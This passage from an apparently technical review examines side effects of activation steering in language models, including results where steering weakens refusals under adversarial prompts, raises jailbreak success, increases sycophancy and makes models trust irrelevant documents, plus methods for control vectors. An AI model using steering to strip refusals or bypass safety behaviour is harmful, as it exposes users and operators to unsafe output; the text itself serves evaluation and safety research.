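| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

Steering reduced safety under adversarial prompts in all 20 combinations of model and method, by 5 to 30 points. Goyal and Daumé describe the loss in Llama-3.1-8B as 35% to 55%, relative to its unsteered score of 0.55. Steering mostly preserved general ability, although one method badly damaged Qwen's.

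Gemma is the clearest case of a hidden side effect, because its score on the ordinary safety test rose slightly while its score on the adversarial test fell by 16 points. In Llama-3.2-3B, the ordinary test showed some sign of the problem. Leaving the harmful requests out of the training examples made little difference to either safety result, so protecting plain refusals in this way neither caused the weakness nor prevented it.

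Goyal and Daumé suggest an explanation based on the model's activations. When they plotted the activations along the two directions of greatest variation, harmful requests with an adversarial prompt in front lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful requests did. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model refuses whenever some internal measure of harm is above zero, and that a plain harmful request scores 5 while one with an adversarial prompt scores 1. Steering that subtracts 2 from both leaves the first at 3, so the model still refuses it, but moves the second to −1, so the model complies. The plot fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, since two directions leave out most of what the activations encode.

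### The same failure with misleading documents

The pattern also appeared when Goyal and Daumé steered the models to follow a supplied document even when it contradicts what the model learned in training. An operator might want this for a system that answers from up-to-date records. The steering vector has to work when the document is relevant, without making the model follow every document it is given.

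Steering Qwen2.5-7B with the difference in averages raised the share of answers that followed a relevant document from 55% to 80%. Accuracy without a document barely changed, from 42% to 40%. But when the model was given a document on the same topic that didn't answer the question, steering cut accuracy from 25% to 4%. For example, a question about who won a college basketball championship in 1994 came with a document that named the 1996 winner. Steering lowered accuracy with these distracting documents by 10 to 25 points for every model and method.

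In each of these cases, a simpler rule may explain what the vector did: disagree with the user, comply with anything that resembles a harmless request, or trust the document. On the prompts researchers usually test, the simpler rule and the intended behaviour lead to the same answer. An evaluator can look for prompts where the answers differ, which are often easy to write once someone has stated the rule.

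### Changes across nine kinds of safety

Such targeted tests require researchers to guess what might go wrong. Siu and colleagues instead tested every intervention on the same 18 datasets, grouped into nine "perspectives" that include refusal, bias, hallucination, social behaviour, reasoning and moral judgement. They applied five steering methods to three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The interventions removed refusals, reduced two kinds of hallucination or reduced two kinds of bias.

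They summarise the changes outside the target perspective in one number:

entanglement = √[ (1/N) Σ (steered score − unsteered score)² ]

where the sum runs over the N datasets in the other perspectives. Squaring stops a gain on one dataset from cancelling a loss on another, and gives large changes more weight. If one of 16 datasets moves by 40 points and the rest stay still, entanglement is 10 points, the same as if all 16 had moved by 10. A plain average of the absolute changes would be 2.5 points in the first case and 10 in the second.

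Squaring also discards the direction of each change. Removing refusals with one method made two of the models less likely to subtly alter a user's opinion when rephrasing it. This improvement raises entanglement as much as an equal loss would. Random error raises it too, because squared errors never cancel. A method with no effect would have an entanglement of about 3 points if each measured change had a typical error of 3 points. Entanglement can help find interventions worth examining, but only the separate scores can show whether a change is harmful.

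Social behaviours such as sycophancy and encouraging users to prolong a conversation worsened by up to 76%. Removing refusals lowered performance on questions of everyday morality by up to 26%. Reasoning scores were more stable, so an evaluator who checked only reasoning would have missed the largest changes.

Changes of this size occurred even though Siu and colleagues tried to limit disruption by discarding any setting whose average KL divergence on ordinary instructions exceeded 0.1. The filter helped, since removing it often more than doubled entanglement. But a model can behave almost normally on ordinary instructions and still change on prompts about morality or politics, which the filter doesn't test.

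Siu and colleagues didn't test steering models to refuse more, because earlier work had found that it makes them refuse everything, and because the unsteered models already complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful requests. Their results therefore don't show what such steering would do, and we can't assume that reversing the vector reverses each side effect.

### Separating 67 behaviours from noise

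Ong and colleagues searched more widely still. They found links between a third to a half of the pairs of behaviours they tested, based on about 128,000 replies per model. They tested each steering vector on six sets of 16 prompts, ranging from coding tasks to borderline-harmful requests. They sampled four replies to each prompt at each of five coefficients, for a total of 1,920 replies per vector.

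With so many comparisons, some links will appear by chance. On the smallest model there were 3,432 pairs to test, so an ordinary 5% threshold would flag about 170 of them even if steering had no side effects at all. The researchers dealt with this in several steps:

1. For each prompt, they fitted a straight line to the judge's score as the coefficient increased. The slope measures how strongly steering one behaviour changes another.
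2. They averaged the slopes over the 96 prompts and compared the average with its standard error.
3. They applied a correction that keeps the expected share of false positives among the flagged links below 5%.
4. They repeated the analysis on two separate halves of the prompts. The rank correlation between the halves was 0.73 to 0.86, depending on the model.

The design could typically detect changes of about 0.10 to 0.12 on the four-point scale, so an unflagged pair may still have a smaller link.

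The number of links also overstates how many separate problems steering causes. A single pattern, ranging from terse replies to elaborate ones, accounts for about 64% of the variation in the effects. A vector that makes a model's replies more elaborate will tend to raise its scores for initiative, depth of explanation and use of examples together. Roughly half of the significant links remained after the researchers removed this pattern, and differences in reply length explained at most 19% of them.

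Many links between behaviours also depend on which one the researcher steers. Steering one of the models toward thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering it toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours where steering each one significantly affected the other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. An evaluator therefore can't assume that an honesty vector leaves brevity unchanged because steering toward brevity left honesty unchanged.

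### Can a forecast choose the tests?

Measuring 67 behaviours for every new vector takes a lot of work, so Ong and colleagues tried to predict side effects from the unsteered model. One common method, checking how similar the new vector's direction is to that of another behaviour's vector, explained at most 23% of the variation in the effects. This similarity is the same whichever of the two behaviours is steered, so it can't predict both effects when steering behaviour A increases B but steering B decreases A.

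Ong and colleagues found that similarity to the refusal vector was no better as a safety check, since it did not correlate positively with the measured effect on refusal. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), however, found that steering can raise the success rate of adversarial prompts by up to 57% and attributed the increase to overlap with the refusal vector. The two results may be compatible, because Ong and colleagues used no adversarial prompts.

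Their own method follows the vector through the model. They recorded activations from 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary replies and used them to fit two things. The first is a matrix W that predicts activations a few layers above the steered layer from those at the steered layer. The second is a probe r for each behaviour, a direction along which the later activations vary with the judge's score. The forecast for steering vector v is

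predicted side effect = (Wv) · r

A large positive value means the vector should increase the behaviour once it is carried to the later layer. The researchers tested this prediction on vectors whose measured effects they had held back.

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, similarity of vectors | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Rank correlation, forecast | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
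| Estimated ceiling from measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The forecast does clearly better than the shortcut but remains far below the ceiling. These correlations cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could recognise reliably. The strongest tenth of the forecast's predictions had the right direction in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction.

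If predicted and actual changes follow a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.35, testing the quarter of behaviours with the highest predicted increases would catch roughly 41% of those in the true top quarter. Choosing at random would catch 25%. The predictions are therefore useful for deciding which behaviours to test first, but the other behaviours still need testing because they would include more than half of the true top quarter.

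Some behaviours change easily whatever the researcher steers, so their average change under other vectors identifies the largest side effects more accurately than the forecast does. An evaluator who has earlier measurements on the same model could start with those behaviours, then use the forecast to judge the direction in which each will change.

Neither guide would have found the weakness in Goyal and Daumé's models, because both predict an average over the six prompt sets, none of which tests resistance to adversarial prompts. The data are also less informative about particular kinds of prompt than about the average. On the smallest model, after the researchers subtracted each pair's average effect, the remaining differences between prompt sets correlated at only 0.28 across repeated measurements. Evaluators still have to decide which requests to try, even when a forecast can suggest that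 refusal will weaken.

Any errors in the LLM judge's ratings also affect the forecasts. A second judge from another company agreed closely with the first, but the comparison with human ratings was much more limited. One of the researchers rated 20 replies for each of 15 behaviours, and agreement reached the target correlation of 0.70 for only four behaviours, including detection of harmful intent.

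### The same requests in another language

All of Goyal and Daumé's data were in English. Yang and colleagues used SteerScope to check whether side effects stay the same when users write in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish. They kept the steering strength chosen in English, used translations of the same requests as prompts, and compared each steered model with the unsteered one in the same language. Comparing within the same language matters because a small model may write worse Korean than English even without steering.

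On Gemma-2-2B, 13 methods had a large enough effect in English to compare, including two forms of prompting and two of fine-tuning. Relevance fell more in the other languages than in English for 11 of them, and fluency fell more for nine. The intended effect, mentioning a chosen concept, mostly held in the other languages. The table shows three of the methods, with English first and the average of the other languages second. All changes are on two-point scales.

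| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 → 1.03 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Difference in averages | 0.31 → 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.61 | 0.26 → 0.58 |
| FLAS | 1.06 → 0.47 | 0.67 → 0.57 | 0.15 → 0.28 |

With the difference-in-averages vector, the benefit stayed the same, but both side effects more than doubled. An operator who checked only that the vector still worked in Korean would miss this increase.

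The loss of relevance shrank for two methods. One is FLAS, which trains a network to produce the intervention from a description of the concept. The other, a single-layer method that adjusts its strength for each token, also lost some of its intended effect. Their smaller losses of relevance may therefore mean that the steering had become weaker rather than safer.

Model size made little difference to the general pattern. On the 9-billion-parameter model, the loss of relevance grew for 14 of the 15 methods that had a large enough effect in English. For the difference-in-means method, it rose from 0.38 to 0.67, although the loss of fluency grew less than in the smaller model.

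### What "no side effects" has to name

Evaluators who report no side effects should name the behaviours, prompts and languages they tested, as well as the model, layer and coefficient. Goyal and Daumé found that steering Gemma-2-2B caused no measurable loss of safety on plainly worded harmful requests in English. With the same vector, safety under adversarial prompts fell from 0.60 to 0.44, so it would be false to say that steering preserved safety.

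For each behaviour, the claim should include the smallest change the test could have detected and indicate whether the prompts covered cases where the intended behaviour and a simpler rule lead to different answers. For an honesty vector, the prompts would need to include users who are right as well as users who are wrong.

No evaluator can test every combination, and requiring it would rule out any intervention, including a new system prompt. A reasonable plan is to screen many behaviours with a few prompts each, then test most thoroughly where a failure would do the most harm. For a vector that makes a model more willing to answer, that would include harmful requests under adversarial prompts in every language the operator supports. The studies here don't cover that combination, because Yang and colleagues' test in other languages measured only the concept, relevance and fluency.

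## What should a steered model be compared with?

Comparing a steered model only with the unsteered model doesn't show whether a side effect is specific to the steering vector, or whether prompting would have avoided it. If steering toward honesty lowers a model's exam score by five points, any vector of that strength might have done the same damage, in which case a better honesty vector wouldn't help. Or a sentence in the prompt might have made the model just as honest without lowering the score.

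| Compare the steered model with | To find out |
|---|---|
| The unsteered model | Did anything change? |
| The same model under a control vector | Did this direction cause the change, or would any disturbance of that size? |
| A prompted or fine-tuned model | Is the cost worth paying? |

### Control vectors of equal length

The usual control is a vector of random numbers, scaled to the steering vector's length and added at the same layer. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) used this control for a vector that makes Gemma-2-9B explain things by analogy. The analogy vector raised the study's summary score from about 3.22 to 3.94, while random vectors left it unchanged. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that random directions had no systematic effect on how often a model declined to answer.

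Steering with a random vector can also change a model's scores. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction lowered the target score by 6.6 percentage points at one steering strength and 7.8 at twice that strength. The steering vector had a much larger effect, differing from the random one by 18 to 34 points. The paper notes that one random direction is a limited control, since another might have had a different effect.

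Equal length also doesn't guarantee an equal disturbance, because the layers above the steered one respond strongly to some directions and barely to others. Suppose, as in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' simplified model, that steering with coefficient c changes the logit of each token i by c times a fixed push mᵢ. If every push is the same, all the logits rise together and the probabilities stay as they were. Only differences between the pushes matter. For small c, the KL divergence between the unsteered and steered probabilities is

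KL ≈ ½ c² Σᵢ pᵢ (mᵢ − m̄)²

where pᵢ is the token's unsteered probability and m̄ is the average push, weighted by those probabilities. The sum is the variance of the pushes. Here are two invented vectors, both of length one:

| | Vector A | Vector B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the pushes | 1 | 0.01 |
| KL divergence at c = 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| Coefficient needed for a KL divergence of 0.1 | 0.45 | 4.5 |

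At the same coefficient, A disturbs the model 100 times as much as B. If A were the steering vector and B the control, the experiment would compare a real disturbance with almost none.

### Matching the disturbance instead

In SteerCheck, Luo and colleagues give every vector the same KL divergence on neutral prompts, which have nothing to do with the behaviour they are steering. They call the average divergence κ (unrelated to the kappa that measures agreement between raters) and approximate it by

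κ ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv

where c is the steering coefficient and v is the vector. The formula follows in three steps:

1. At c = 0 the steered and unsteered models are identical, so κ = 0.
2. KL divergence can't be negative, so zero is its minimum and the slope there is zero. Close to such a minimum, a smooth curve looks like a parabola, ½c² times a number that measures its curvature.
3. The curvature depends on the direction of v. The Fisher information matrix, F, is a square table with one row and one column for each dimension of the activations, and it contains the curvature for every direction. The expression vᵀFv, which means Σᵢⱼ vᵢFᵢⱼvⱼ, gives the curvature along v. It plays the same role as the variance of the pushes in the example, averaged over the neutral prompts and tokens.

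An evaluator gives two vectors the same κ by using a smaller coefficient for the one with the larger vᵀFv. Luo and colleagues search for a coefficient that puts the measured κ between 0.09 and 0.11, rather than relying on the approximation. They don't look at any behaviour scores during the search.

The formula also shows what the matched comparison measures. For small c, steering changes a behaviour score s by about c × vᵀg, where g lists how fast the score rises with each dimension of the activations. Solving the formula for κ gives c = √(2κ / vᵀFv), so

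change in s ≈ √(2κ) × vᵀg / √(vᵀFv)

With κ fixed, vectors differ only in how much they change the behaviour for a given amount of disturbance to ordinary text.

The match holds only for the chosen prompts and number of tokens. Luo and colleagues measured κ over 16 tokens, so two matched vectors could still differ in how much they disturb arithmetic, responses to hostile prompts or the end of a long reply. Siu and colleagues' KL filter, which used ordinary instructions, had the same weakness. The results also can't be extrapolated to stronger steering, because in Luo and colleagues' checks κ grew with the square of the coefficient but the effect on behaviour was not proportional to √κ.

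### What 960 controls did

Luo and colleagues steered Qwen3-14B against sycophancy with a CAA vector and compared it with 960 control vectors, 320 of each of three kinds. The first kind was fully random. The second was a random mixture of the eight directions along which the activations vary most. For the third, they reused the original example pairs but flipped a coin for each pair to decide which answer to subtract from the other.

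All the vectors had the same κ to within about 10%. The score was the difference in logits between two fixed answers, and the CAA vector raised it by 4.23. The cosines in the table compare each control's direction with that of the CAA vector, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles.

| Control | 95th percentile of effects | Controls that beat CAA | Cosine with CAA above 0.5 |
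|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| Main eight directions | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 7.8% |
| Shuffled pairs | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25.3% |

The fully random vectors raised the score by 1.12 on average, or 26.5% of the CAA vector's effect. The data don't support subtracting this amount from the CAA vector's effect to correct for disturbance. If disturbance added 1.12 regardless of direction, the effects of the CAA vector and its exact reverse would also average 1.12. They moved the score by 4.23 and −3.90, an average of only 0.17.

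The shuffled controls have a different problem, because many are nearly copies of the vector they are supposed to test. Suppose 100 pairs all have the same activation difference, and the coin flips reverse 45 of them. The average shrinks to a tenth of its original length but keeps the same direction. Raising its coefficient until κ reaches 0.1 gives back the original vector. Using more pairs wouldn't help, because the larger coefficient would make up for the shorter average.

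Real pairs agree only partly, so shuffled vectors range from close to the original vector to close to its reverse. All four shuffled vectors that beat the CAA vector had a cosine similarity to it above 0.8. When Luo and colleagues simulated shuffling for 21 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, between 15% and 48% of the shuffled vectors had a cosine similarity to the original of at least 0.5.

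The CAA vector's average effect passed the preset test against the other two kinds of control but failed against the shuffled pairs. The shuffled-pair vectors are near-copies of the CAA vector, so this failure is weak evidence that the CAA vector isn't specific. Passing against random vectors is also weaker evidence of specificity than it sounds, because controls with a cosine of only about 0.3 with the CAA vector produced 73% of its effect. The result shows that direction matters, but not that only this direction would work. It also comes from one behaviour at one layer of one model.

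### Why Raj's controls averaged zero

Raj tested 20 controls of each kind at each of his 109 selected settings and found that they had almost no effect on average. The CAA vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average.

| Control | Average gain | Settings where CAA beat the controls' 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Random, equal length | 0.001 | 96% |
| Shuffled pairs | 0.001 | 72% |
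| Random, matched by KL divergence | 0.003 | 84% |

Much of the apparent disagreement with SteerCheck may come from how Raj averages his results. He steers both toward and against each behaviour, and counts a change as positive if it goes in the intended direction and negative if it doesn't. Suppose any disturbance raises the sycophancy score by 0.03. Random vectors then get 0.03 when he steers toward sycophancy and −0.03 when he steers against it, which average to zero even though the vectors moved the score every time.

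Luo and colleagues always count a rise in their score as positive, so a drift like this doesn't cancel out. If they had combined both directions as Raj did, their random vectors would also have averaged near zero, because a random vector is as likely to point one way as the other. Separate averages for steering toward and against each behaviour would show whether Raj's random vectors caused such a drift.

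The disturbances may also have differed in size. Luo and colleagues fixed κ near 0.1 over 16 tokens. Raj matched each random vector to whatever KL divergence the CAA vector caused at a single token, on 48 prompts about the other six behaviours. If his CAA vectors changed the model's output on those prompts only slightly, so did the random vectors. He also reports probabilities instead of logits, and probabilities barely change when a model already strongly prefers one answer.

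The wording of SteerCheck's examples might have made a drift more likely. In the pairs used to build the vector, the answer that resists the user always begins with "No" and the sycophantic one with "Yes". If the test items follow the same pattern, any disturbance that makes the model say "Yes" less often would look like reduced sycophancy.

The studies' results for shuffled pairs are more similar than their averages suggest. Raj's shuffled controls average almost zero, as expected if they point toward the original vector about as often as away from it. But individual controls often came close to the CAA vector or beat it. In Llama 3.1, the CAA vector exceeded the 97.5th percentile of its shuffled controls in only 53% of settings.

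### Testing the damage rather than the benefit

Matched random vectors can also help identify the cause of a side effect. If they lower an exam score as much as the steering vector does, the loss comes from disturbing the model's activations in general, and a developer could try steering more weakly or at fewer tokens. If they don't lower the score, the loss comes from the steering vector's direction, and the developer needs a different vector. For example, *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* links weaker resistance to jailbreaks with the steering vector's overlap with the refusal direction. A random vector would have almost no such overlap.

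Even when a loss is specific to the steering direction, the intended concept may not be the cause. If a vector meant to represent honesty has captured a preference for the letter B, it would lower scores in a way that random vectors don't. Comparing it with random vectors couldn't distinguish this from a real conflict between honesty and exam performance.

Evaluators also need to average losses differently from Raj's behavioural gains, without flipping the sign for one steering direction. A five-point drop in an exam score is a loss whether the developer was steering toward honesty or away from it, so flipping the sign would cancel real damage. An average behavioural gain of zero therefore can't show that random vectors are harmless.

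A few studies have measured side effects under control vectors, with mixed results. Ong and colleagues found that random vectors barely changed the 67 behaviours they rated. But the random vectors that Ardoin and colleagues used as signatures lowered Ministral-3-8B's MMLU score by more than four points, so merely disturbing the activations can damage some models.

Yang and colleagues include a control vector in SteerScope, computed by randomly regrouping the examples and taking the difference in averages. On Gemma-2-9B it lowered relevance by 0.02 and fluency by 0.03 on two-point scales, while the real difference in averages lowered them by 0.38 and 0.14. This suggests that the larger drops come from the vector's direction, but the control vector may also have been much shorter, because averages of randomly regrouped examples tend to be close together. The paper does not report matching the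 two vectors for length or KL divergence.

Controls taken from sparse autoencoders did more damage. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that amplifying either a refusal feature or an unrelated philosophy feature lowered a Phi model's benchmark scores. The paper concludes that the losses were not specific to steering for safety. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), steering with a randomly chosen feature cut refusals almost to zero, even on unsafe prompts. An autoencoder's features are directions the model's activations use, so later layers probably respond to them more strongly than to a random vector of the same length.

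Only Luo and colleagues seem to have compared the quality of replies under controls matched by KL divergence. Their judge checked whether each reply was factually correct, coherent, relevant, free of repetition and refusals, and suitably related to the user's view. The table gives the share of replies that met all these conditions.

| Model | Unsteered | CAA vector | Matched controls (medians) |
|---|---|---|---|
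| Qwen3-14B | 80.5% | 77.3% | 81.2% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 92.2% | 85.9% | 89.1–90.6% |

In both models, the CAA vector lowered quality more than the typical control did, which suggests that most of the loss came from its direction. This is weak evidence, because the judge had failed its check against human labels. No study appears to have compared a steering vector's losses on a benchmark such as MMLU or GSM8K with those of controls matched by KL divergence.

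### Would a prompt have done the job?

Even a loss that clearly comes from the steering direction may be acceptable if no other method achieves the same effect with a smaller loss. Yang and colleagues compared steering with prompting on two Gemma-2 models, using a prompt that another language model wrote for each concept. No activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than this prompt without a larger average side effect across their eleven measures.

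The table shows some of the results for the 9-billion-parameter model in English, on two-point scales. A-PSR steers at every layer and adjusts the steering strength for each token. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Fixed, blunt prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
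| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Difference in averages | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| LoRA | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 |

The difference in averages does worse than the written prompt in every column. A-PSR has a stronger effect than the written prompt but also larger losses. Neither steering method therefore produced a stronger effect with smaller losses, though a developer who needs the stronger effect might still choose A-PSR.

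The choice of prompt also affects the comparison. The blunt prompt tells the model to include the concept even if the answer makes no sense, and it reduces relevance far more than the written prompt does. Steering would look better in a paper that used only the blunt prompt as its baseline. However, Yang and colleagues gave steering an advantage by trying most adjustable methods at 14 strengths, while each prompt had only one version.

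SteerScope's main task is to add a concept, which is easy to request in words. Macocco and colleagues also tested removing toxicity, using prompts designed to provoke toxic text. Prompting and fine-tuning beat steering at adding concepts, but all three steering methods removed toxicity better than prompting or fine-tuning did. The toxicity scores are fairly trustworthy, since the LLM judge gave the same rating as human readers in 172 of 200 cases.

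This exception concerns the benefit of steering more than its side effects. Macocco and colleagues' main fluency results come from adding concepts, and their judge often failed to return an instruction-following score for toxic prompts, so steering may have removed more toxicity while doing more damage. They used simple instructions, such as to avoid anything harmful, and acknowledge that more carefully optimised prompts might do better. They tried to remove only toxicity.

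The right comparison for honesty steering depends on who controls the prompt. In Herbster and colleagues' scenarios, an honest system prompt produced more honest and more coherent replies than steering under a deceptive prompt. An operator who wants honest replies should try asking for them first. But if the operator might tell the model to deceive, an honest system prompt isn't an option, so steering should be compared with fine-tuning or with safeguards that the operator can't remove.
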